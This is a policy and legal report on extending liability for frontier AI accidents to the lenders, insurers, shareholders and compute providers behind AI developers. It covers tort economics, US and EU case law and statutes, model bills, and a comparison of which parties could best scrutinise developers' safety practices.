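# Liability rules that make lenders, insurers and compute providers assess AI developers' safety practices

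## Why liability might reach beyond the AI developer

Extended liability legally requires those who financed, insured or supplied a wrongdoer to pay for harm the wrongdoer caused. The rationale is that they have money to lose and some influence over the wrongdoer's behaviour. Applied to artificial intelligence, it would make lenders, insurers and compute providers (companies that rent out the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) pay for part of the damage caused by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The case for such a rule starts from a gap in ordinary accident law. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and a severe AI accident could cost far more than the developer owns.

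### How liability produces care

Tort law allows accident victims to recover losses from whoever caused the accident. Economists treat it largely as a way of putting a price on risk. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, Shavell (2005) writes the total cost of a risky activity as x + p(x)h, where x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. More care lowers p, at a diminishing rate. Care is at its best level when the last dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar.

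Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. It therefore bears both its spending on care and the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and has an incentive to minimize the total. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to set a standard and compare the injurer's conduct with it. If the court sets the standard at the level of care that minimizes the total, the injurer will meet it, because taking less care would expose it to the full expected harm and taking more would add expense without reducing its liability.

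In theory, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions, but they differ in how much of the dangerous activity takes place. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays for its precautions but leaves victims to bear the remaining accidents, so it does too much of any activity that stays dangerous even when done carefully. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. Shavell points out that negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because a judge must work out what good care would have been and then find out what the injurer did. The standard of care cannot include a precaution that nobody outside the company can observe.

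Negligence is the default liability standard for frontier AI developers in the United States. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give the example of a company that tests its own model by prompting it to write a computer worm, then fails to contain the worm. It spreads to millions of machines, and the company may be liable for careless testing. Courts impose strict liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Frontier development could conceivably qualify, though courts are reluctant to add activities to that category. Product liability, which mixes strict and negligence-like standards, might also apply if courts classify AI systems as products.

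### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed parties that cannot pay their full damages, which he called "judgment proof" even if they have substantial assets. Such a party treats liability above its assets as equal to its assets. To someone with $30,000, for example, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000.

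Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has assets of $100bn and its next model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $1,000bn. A $2bn precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10bn to $5bn, so the precaution is worth $5bn to society. But the developer can lose only its $100bn, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.5bn, from $1bn to $0.5bn. A developer that considers only its finances would therefore not spend $2bn on the precaution. In the notation above, it minimises x + p(x)y, where y is its assets, so it values every reduction in risk at a tenth of what that reduction is worth to society.

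That calculation assumes strict liability. Negligence gives a judgment-proof party sharper incentives, as Shavell says. If a court would certainly find the developer careless for skipping the precaution, paying for it lets the developer escape liability and save the whole expected loss of $1bn, rather than the half it would save under strict liability. The developer would still decline the precaution at a price of $2bn. Its assets would have to reach about $200bn under negligence, or about $400bn under strict liability, before the precaution paid for itself. Liability can therefore give a developer reason to take the precaution even if it could not pay for the whole catastrophe, but only if it could pay for a good part.

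The ranking of the two rules is open to dispute. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that care costs effort rather than money, a difference he thought unimportant. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Shavell's ranking still holds in the example. Victims cannot collect money the developer has already spent on safety, but a 0.5% chance of their missing $2bn is worth only $0.01bn to the developer. The answer may differ with other costs and probabilities, so a legislature should not choose negligence based on the 1986 model alone.

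The same cap on losses distorts the decision whether to build the model. A company liable for all the harm would spend $2bn on the precaution, accept $5bn of remaining expected harm, and go ahead only if the model was worth more than $7bn. The judgment-proof developer skips the precaution, counts an expected loss of $1bn, and goes ahead with a model worth $1.5bn. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

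How much this problem affects frontier developers depends on the size of the accident. Jean Eaglesham writes in a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that the biggest developers can afford many liabilities but that a major incident could overwhelm them. The problem is mostly confined to rare, very large accidents and hardly arises with a copyright claim or a chatbot's bad advice. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms that exceed its capitalisation.

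A developer might also take too little care for reasons unrelated to its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share, overconfidence among founders, and the hope of a government bailout. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, and argues for a form of compulsory insurance.) More capital would not fix any of these problems, but an outside party with its own money at risk and no stake in the race might. This is another argument for extending liability to such parties, and it applies even if the developer could pay for the harm it causes.

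### Limited liability

Because of limited liability, losses stop at the developer's own assets. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so if it cannot pay its debts, they can lose what they put into their shares, but its creditors generally have no claim on their other property. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, observe that shareholders can therefore profit from a business whose net value to society is negative. The usual defence is that companies need limited liability to raise capital efficiently. Hansmann and Kraakman reject the standard arguments for limited liability against tort victims, but concede that the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish.

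Lenders are even less exposed to the loss. As creditors, they compete with the victims for whatever the company has left, and a secured lender, which has a claim on specific assets, collects before the victims do. Suppose that $40bn of the developer's $100bn came from secured loans. After the accident, the lenders take their $40bn, provided the collateral has kept its value, and the victims divide the other $60bn. The shareholders now have only $60bn to lose, so the precaution is worth $0.3bn to them, and the lenders have no financial reason to ask about it.

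Unsecured lenders would share the developer's assets with the victims in proportion to their claims and recover less than $4bn of their $40bn, so they do have a reason to ask about its safety practices. Other financial firms have some reason to ask too. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that banks already watch borrowers for illegal activity that might impair collateral, and that insurers watch policyholders for breaches that might lead to claims. But each does so to protect its own money, so its interest in the developer's safety is limited to the amount of the loan or the policy.

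Companies structure themselves to take advantage of these limits, a practice that Che and Spier (2008) call *Strategic Judgment Proofing*. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies that moved dangerous operations into separate subsidiaries so that a judgment against one would not reach the rest of the group. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. By comparing changes over time between groups, they found that stronger protection for parents raised the subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They attribute the rise to lower investment in pollution controls and found little evidence that higher output caused it. The effect is moderate, and industrial pollution is a more familiar risk than an AI catastrophe,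 but the result is in the direction the theory predicts.

### Reaching other parties

Shavell ended his 1986 article with a list of possible remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. The list also included extending liability to parties who have some relationship with the injurer. He reasoned that the risk would fall if those parties had assets of their own at stake and could control what the injurer does.

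Suppose that, in this example, a lender with $400bn of assets must pay whatever the developer cannot, an arrangement known as residual liability. The precaution now saves the lender 0.5% of $400bn, or $2bn, on top of the $0.5bn it saves the developer. It therefore costs $2bn and saves them $2.5bn in total. The lender can make the precaution a condition of the loan and, if the developer resists, offer cheaper credit in return.

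The bargain works only if the lender can find out whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise, the lender will charge for the risk either way, and the developer, whose own stake has not changed, will still skip the precaution. Shavell proved that compulsory full insurance leads to the right precautions when insurers can observe care and set premiums by it. If they cannot observe it, a fully insured injurer takes no care, which is worse than leaving the injurer uninsured.

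Legal scholars have approached the same problem through corporate fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for liability that falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. One example is the underwriter of a share offering, the bank that brings a company's new shares to market. Under US securities law, an underwriter can be liable when the company commits fraud in the offering, and to avoid this it has to carry out due diligence, an investigation of the company and its risks. The bank therefore has a reason to examine the company's books, and the company must let it do so in order to sell its shares.

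A compute provider that can suspend service can act as a gatekeeper, but extended liability could also reach parties with nothing left to withhold, such as an investor that has already bought a developer's bonds and has no right to demand early repayment. The choice between possible defendants depends largely on this difference. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) sets a demanding test even for parties that have the power to refuse. Gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct liability for the wrongdoer, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives would, and Tuch thinks the conditions for this are hard to establish.

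Residual liability also covers only damages that the developer owes and leaves unpaid, so a lender would owe nothing if the developer were not liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular AI system, that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider it unfair, and that harms such as election interference fit poorly into tort law.

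### Who stands behind frontier developers

In late 2026 the same companies often fill more than one of these roles. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and rented it data-centre capacity, and Amazon and Google have done both for Anthropic. A rule aimed at compute providers may therefore apply to a major shareholder, whose interest in the developer's growth conflicts with its interest in checking safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell shares to the public, which would add many small owners with little say over safety.

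Insurers have much less at stake. According to the Hindustan Times report, specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the few companies with a policy for errors by AI models, offers limits of up to $50m, or one two-thousandth of the assets of the developer in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. These claims come from people who sell insurance, though they have little reason to exaggerate the need for cover they cannot supply. Even a small policy can lead to some scrutiny of a model, because insurers often test how frequently it makes errors before they agree to cover it.

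### Compensation and checks

A legislature might extend liability to compensate victims, or to make lenders, insurers and compute providers examine a developer's safety practices before and while they deal with it. These aims can require different rules. A public compensation fund pays victims but gives no one a reason to examine the developer. A due-diligence defence, which frees a bank from liability if it proves that it investigated with reasonable care, encourages investigation but may leave victims unpaid. Shavell saw a similar conflict in compulsory insurance, and thought that where it would make injurers less careful, it might be better to require victims to carry more cover of their own. This report focuses on getting these firms to examine developers' safety practices, and considers compensation only where a rule improves one at the expense of the other.

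The main doubt about extending liability is that a liable party may protect itself against loss without making the developer any safer. Tuch counts this among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability in general, because gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing.

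## What lenders, insurers and compute providers answer for today

Under current American and European law, companies that finance, insure or host an AI developer seldom pay for the harm it causes. They become liable mainly when they take over the developer's business, knowingly help it do wrong, or are careless themselves. A lender or cloud company that examines a developer closely gains knowledge and often some influence, which can increase its risk of liability, so the law discourages close examination.

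### Lenders and shareholders

Limited liability protects shareholders unless a court pierces the corporate veil, which means disregarding the company's separate existence and making its owners pay its debts. The test varies by state. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's version in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A plaintiff must show that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the shareholder used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Owning all the shares is not enough. If a developer had its own staff, assets and business, its shareholders would probably stay protected even if an accident cost ten times what the company owned.

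The plaintiff in *Garcia* was the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer. She alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google in a deal that left the company a shell. The court let her gather evidence for this theory, but only to decide whether it had jurisdiction over the founders.

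Shareholders are also liable for their own wrongs. A lawsuit over a killing in Connecticut names Microsoft, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and 20 unidentified OpenAI employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs accuse Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If they prove this, Microsoft's liability would be based on its role in the release, not on its shareholding in OpenAI.

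A lender can become liable if it takes control of the borrower. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that Cargill, which financed a local grain elevator, had become the elevator's principal and owed about $2m to farmers whom the elevator had failed to pay. The facts against Cargill included its constant recommendations to the elevator's managers, its right to enter the premises and audit the books, and its veto over other borrowing. The court accepted that many of these facts are common in ordinary lending, but based its decision on their combination. The farmers' claims were for unpaid contracts, so the case is only a rough guide to liability for accidents. A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement whose breach gives the lender rights, such as early repayment. A covenant that required a developer to test its models would probably not amount to control.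 A lender that chose the tests, read the results and decided which models the developer could release would face a greater risk of liability.

Banks also face claims for aiding and abetting, usually from the victims of a customer's fraud. Under the cases that the Florida district court reviewed, the plaintiff must prove that the customer committed a wrong, that the bank actually knew of it, and that the bank substantially assisted it. Ignoring red flags does not count as actual knowledge, even if the bank should have worked out what was happening. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), however, a claim survived because the bank's own fraud investigator had looked into a Ponzi schemer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. Wells Fargo would have had a better defence if nobody had investigated. A lender would give plaintiffs the same kind of evidence if its engineers wrote a memo about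 a developer's weak safeguards and it then paid out the next part of the loan.

### Insurers

An insurer owes what its policy promises. A liability policy usually requires it to pay the damages the policyholder owes, up to a limit, and often the cost of defending the claim. If a developer with $50m of cover causes $5bn of harm, the insurer normally pays at most $50m of the damages, regardless of how dangerous the model was or how little the insurer asked about it.

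In most American states, a victim must win a judgment against the policyholder before collecting from the insurer. Wisconsin's direct-action statute instead lets a victim sue a negligent party's insurer from the start. Louisiana long did the same, but in 2024 its legislature limited the right to certain situations, such as the policyholder's insolvency. In Britain, the Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 2010 transfers an insolvent company's rights under its policy to the people it harmed, so they need not share the insurance money with its other creditors. These laws matter a good deal to the victims of a bankrupt developer, but they change the insurer's incentives little because the policy's limit and exclusions still apply.

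An insurer can owe more than its policy limit if it handles a claim in bad faith. Suppose victims offer to settle for the policy limit of $50m, the insurer refuses in the hope of a smaller verdict, and a jury awards $500m. In many states the insurer must pay the whole $500m if a reasonable insurer, facing the entire loss itself, would have accepted the offer. The developer holds the right to sue for this and can usually assign it to the victims. The threat of a bad-faith claim encourages insurers to settle promptly after an accident, but gives them no reason to ask beforehand how a developer tests its models.

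An insurer can become liable by inspecting a policyholder. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held a workers' compensation insurer liable to workers hurt when a construction hoist fell, because the insurer had inspected the site carelessly. Under the same rule, anyone who undertakes a safety service for someone else can owe a duty of care to third parties if doing it carelessly increases the danger or if people rely on the service. Several states have since passed laws protecting insurers that inspect. Without such protection, an insurer, lender or cloud company that volunteers to vet a model risks liability that it could avoid by not vetting at all.

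### Compute providers in American courts

Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company and releases a model with weak safeguards, and an attacker uses the model to write a computer worm. A victim could accuse the cloud company of aiding and abetting. The leading authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for knowingly letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms.

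The Court rejected the claim unanimously. Drawing on the common law, it required a wrongful act by the person the defendant helped, the defendant's general awareness of its role in illegal or tortious activity, and knowing and substantial assistance with the wrong itself. Courts judge whether assistance was substantial by factors such as its amount and duration, the defendant's state of mind and its relationship with the wrongdoer. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The family did not show knowing and substantial assistance, because the platforms had treated Islamic State much as they treated everyone else and the complaint was mostly about their failure to act. The Court found that communications companies have no duty to cut off customers they discover are using the service for illicit ends. It added that even if such a duty existed,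 the platforms' distant inaction would not be aiding and abetting. A legislature that ordered cloud companies to drop dangerous developers would therefore have to specify who can sue a company that fails to do so.

In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so the decision does not bind state courts that hear ordinary injury claims. But its reasoning comes from the common law, and other courts use it. In June 2025 the Court also rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided and abetted unlawful sales to drug cartels. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) concluded from that ruling that routine business which incidentally helps criminals is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting.

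The worm's victim would struggle to show that the cloud company knew about the attacker. The victim would have a better chance with a claim based on the developer's release of a defective model, since the cloud company may have known about the weak safeguards. In *Garcia*, the Florida district court allowed a claim of this kind to go forward in May 2025. Google had supplied Character Technologies with cloud services, including specialised AI chips, and had received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product-liability wrong, because the maker of a defective product can be liable without knowing about the defect. The court replied that a plaintiff could still prove that Google knew. It inferred possible knowledge from internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier model. The founders had worked on LaMDA at Google and,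 the mother said, had built Character.AI on it. The court distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had offered these services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to this one. A frontier developer's contract for a large cluster of chips looks much more like Google's arrangement with Character Technologies than like a Twitter account.

The court also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. She would have to prove either that the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or that Google substantially participated in building it into the product and so made the product defective. The court relied on the allegation that Google contributed AI technology as well as chips, so a company that supplied only chips would have a better defence.

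*Garcia* is weak authority for all this. At that stage the court had to take the mother's allegations as true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not yet hear evidence that Google or Character had fixed the early concerns. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. More rulings may come from California, where plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge in July 2026 that about two dozen chatbot-harm suits against OpenAI and Microsoft could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

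Copyright holders face a stricter rule. On March 25th 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court threw out a $1bn verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement, and that knowing about it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. A publisher suing a cloud company over a model that reproduces its books would have to show, for instance, that the company had promoted the model for copying. Renting out chips does not prove intent by itself,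 because chips have many lawful uses.

A separate copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, still applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court had rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

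*Cox* does not govern claims for injury or property damage. But all nine justices voted to reverse, and Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, observed that when Congress wants secondary liability, it ordinarily writes it into a statute. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. She warned that internet providers would have little reason to keep their policies against repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service notes that these policies were only ever a condition for a legal defence. Compute providers might likewise stop checking developers if checking only protected them from a liability they did not face anyway.

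The worm's victim could instead claim that the cloud company was negligent. The duty to take reasonable care applies even without a contract between the two, as van der Merwe and colleagues write. But courts are much more reluctant to make one business responsible for controlling another, and they tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. The victim would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable cloud company would have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. If the cloud company could only have ended the contract, it would reply that the developer would have rented chips elsewhere. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Drexel University law professor Anat Lior says that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts may deserve a share when their choices contribute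 to the harm.

Courts have the most room to extend negligence law without a new statute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers, but warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. This concern is at least as serious for a compute provider or lender, which can often avoid learning about the risks by not asking.

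### Hosting and product liability in the European Union

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability for information they store for customers, as long as they do not actually know of illegal activity or content. If the claim is for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. Governments may not impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what customers store.

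The Act's preamble lists cloud computing among hosting services, so the exemption plausibly covers a company that stores a developer's model. It is less clear that renting out chips for training counts as storing information, or that a dangerous model is illegal content. The exemption does not apply when the host controls the customer, so Google could hardly use it for the models of its subsidiary DeepMind. A plaintiff who defeats the exemption must still prove a claim under national law, which usually means showing fault, damage and a causal link between them.

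The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9th 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for the damage a defective product causes even if it was not at fault. The plaintiff must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though a court may presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some losses of property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose computers the worm destroyed would have to sue under other law.

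The makers of components can be liable too. A component may be a piece of software or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Cloud computing that runs a model might fit this definition, since the model cannot produce output without it. But a component's maker is liable only if the component was defective and made the product defective. A cloud company whose servers worked properly would not be liable for a flaw in the model, though it might be liable if its poor security had let someone tamper with the model.

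When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable under the directive. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. A cloud company that sells an American developer's model to European customers is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only rents out chips. The directive does not include banks or insurers among the parties it makes liable.

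### AI statutes and model bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards, but it does not make lenders, insurers or compute providers liable for a developer's accident. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law emphasises transparency over liability and limits penalties to $1m, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. The law mentions a developer's affiliates, but it does so to count their revenue towards the size threshold for the stricter duties. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places its safety duties on large developers and not on their financiers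 or compute providers.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage. The bill would exempt passive investors and lenders unless they exercise day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It would also exempt cloud companies that do not "direct or materially shape" that work. A cloud company that insisted on particular safety tests before a release might be shaping the model's evaluation, and so lose this exemption. It could still rely on a more general clause that confines liability to developers, but a cautious lawyer would advise it to stay out of testing. Exempt companies would remain liable under any other law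 that applies to them.

The bill may also unintentionally void developers' insurance for liability under the Act. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a developer against that liability. The clause is meant to stop developers from pushing liability onto smaller firms, but a liability insurance policy is also such a contract, and the bill makes no exception for insurance. A court might exempt insurance based on the clause's purpose, but a legislature that wanted insurers to scrutinise developers would need to write the exemption into the bill.

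A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), comes closer to making hosts pay. Its definition of a distributor includes any company that makes a frontier model available to third parties in the course of business, "including by hosting". If the model is defective and the distributor's acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, the distributor is jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full damages from it. This would cover a cloud company that offers a developer's model to its own customers, but probably not one that only rents out chips for training. Like its companion, the bill does not count passive lenders as developers. When courts divide damages among several defendants, they must consider how much information each had about the model's behaviour and risks, so a host that had studied the model closely could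 owe a larger share.

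## Choosing which party to make liable

A legislature that wants outsiders to check frontier developers can place liability on several groups, though none is ideal. Compute providers come closest, because developers need their chips and the largest providers could pay a very large judgment. But some of these companies also own big stakes in the developers they would be checking. Banks have less of a conflict of interest, but a developer with plenty of cash may not need their loans. Most other candidates have too little power over the developer, too little information about it, or too little money.

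### Five tests

The most important test is whether a party has leverage, meaning it can withhold something that the developer needs and cannot easily replace. Leverage makes a party a gatekeeper, but it can run out. A bank loses it once it pays out a loan, and a chip designer loses it once it delivers the chips. To judge a party's leverage, a legislature should ask what the developer would do if that party refused to deal with it. If another supplier would take the business within weeks, the party has little leverage.

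Visibility is the ability to find out how the developer handles safety. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a guide for legislators, points out that outsiders can easily verify whether a developer submitted a model for review before release, but have much more difficulty verifying whether its internal practices match its public commitments. A party that sees little today may still pass this test if a contract or statute could give it the right to inspect.

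The cost of checking matters because tort law tries to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. People often disagree about which party that is. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, an AI system gives false medical information. The developer, the company that deployed the system, the platform that spread the answer and the user could each have prevented the harm at some cost. For extended liability, the relevant cost is examining the developer and getting it to change its safety practices. The total grows with the number of liable parties, since 20 lenders may commission 20 reviews of the same model.

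The liable party must also be able to pay damages, or it will be judgment-proof too. The precaution in the earlier example was worth $2bn to a lender with $400bn of assets. A lender with $10bn of assets would gain only $50m from the same precaution and would have little reason to ask for it.

Finally, a party has a conflict of interest if it profits from the risk it is meant to check. This conflict is fairly small for lenders, because a borrower that doubles in value still pays them the same interest. It is large for shareholders, because limited liability caps their losses but not their gains.

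A legislature can test for leverage first, because a party without it cannot stop a dangerous release however much it knows. The legislature should exclude such a party unless the statute can supply the leverage, as a duty to insure would do for insurers. It can then consider visibility, which a right to inspect can improve, and cost, which a single examiner working for all the liable parties can reduce. Next, a party without enough money may still be a useful checker, but a richer party needs to be liable for what it cannot pay. Last, if a party has a conflict of interest, the legislature has to make its liability large enough to outweigh its profit.

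### How the candidates compare

These ratings are rough judgements about a large American developer in late 2026.

| Party | Leverage | Visibility | Cost of checking | Ability to pay | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Medium, until they lend | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Bondholders | Low after purchase | Low | High, as there are many | Medium | Low |
| Venture investors | High in a young company, until they invest | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
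| Public shareholders | Low | Low | High, as there are many | High in total | High |
| Insurers | Low unless the law requires cover | Medium | Medium | Low for catastrophes | Low |
| Compute providers | High | Medium | Medium | High | High if they also invest |
| Chip designers | High, until they deliver | Low | High | High | High |
| Rival developers | Low | Low, despite their expertise | Low with access | Medium | Mixed |

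Whether to make banks liable is a close call, because a developer may not need their credit. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had a $15bn credit line from banks. Anthropic could have ignored a threat to withdraw that line.

Lenders have more influence over Anthropic's supply of chips. In a series of deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. One deal raised $35bn and another, announced in October, was worth $63bn. Anthropic is not the borrower, so a statute that covered only loans to developers would miss the lending Anthropic most depends on. The chip designer Broadcom backs much of this debt, which gives the lenders less reason to worry about Anthropic's conduct.

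Compute providers are a better choice than chip designers, even though designers seem to have more leverage than anyone. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80% to 95%, but a designer cannot take back a chip it has sold, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately. Restrictions on chips are also blunt, because the same chips are used for medical research and weapons development. It is less clear how much compute providers can learn about a customer's model. Broadcom, a chip designer, might still be worth making liable as a guarantor of loans, since it could refuse to guarantee the next one.

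A venture fund can insist on safety conditions before it invests in a young company, but it may have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. By the time a developer lists its shares, it has thousands of owners who know little about its safety work. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. Anthropic said in a blog post that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July. An investor could not tell from that figure whether a particular model was safe to release.

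### When the investor is also the supplier

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19th 2026. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of its capital stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, these stakes were worth about $159bn and $147bn.

The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic must also spend at least $110bn on computing power from Amazon by 2036 and $114.5bn on capacity from Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025.

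Amazon's stake in Anthropic could lead it to oppose a delay that would benefit society. Suppose that delaying a model would cost Anthropic's shareholders $30bn but cut the chance of a $2,000bn accident by two percentage points. The delay would reduce expected harm by $40bn, which is more than it costs. Amazon would bear $4.4bn of that cost through its shares. If the accident made those shares worthless, Amazon would lose $159bn, so the delay would reduce its expected loss by only $3.2bn. Amazon would therefore prefer to go ahead without the delay.

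Now suppose that the victims recover $1,000bn from Anthropic and that Amazon must pay 14.7% of the remaining damages. The delay then saves Amazon another $2.9bn, bringing its total savings to $6.1bn, so Amazon would support the delay. Liability in proportion to ownership removes the conflict because Amazon bears the same share of the losses as it receives of the profits.

Amazon's other roles make this less certain. In the example, it gains a net $1.7bn from the delay, so it would no longer favour the delay if it lost more than that in rent and sales fees. Anthropic owes Amazon minimum payments even if it delays a model, which reduces this risk, but Amazon might forfeit them if it suspended the service itself. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend regulating companies according to their role in the chain that leads to harm. Under a liability rule of this kind, Amazon would owe one share as an investor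 and another as a compute provider. If a statute let it choose to owe only the smaller share, part of its profit would not be matched by liability.

An investor that also has a stake in a competing developer has less reason than other shareholders to resist delays. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon had invested $50bn in OpenAI two months earlier. If Anthropic delayed a model and lost customers to OpenAI, Amazon would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI stake. It might even welcome some delays for commercial reasons, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make or sell models that compete with Claude. Any of them could cut off a competitor and cite safety as the reason. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's dependence on these firms could lead to conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

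A developer's compute supplier can also be a rival that owns no shares in it. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, up to $120.5bn for computing power under deals that run into 2029. SpaceXAI would gain customers if Claude failed, but it would lose about $3.1bn a month in rent if Anthropic itself failed. It is hard to say which consideration would matter more to SpaceXAI.

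### Unlimited liability for shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman would apply proportional liability to every shareholder. If a company could not pay its tort damages, each shareholder would owe the same percentage of the shortfall as it owns of the company's shares. In their example, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire causes $200m more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10m under proportional liability, but could owe the full $200m under joint and several liability.

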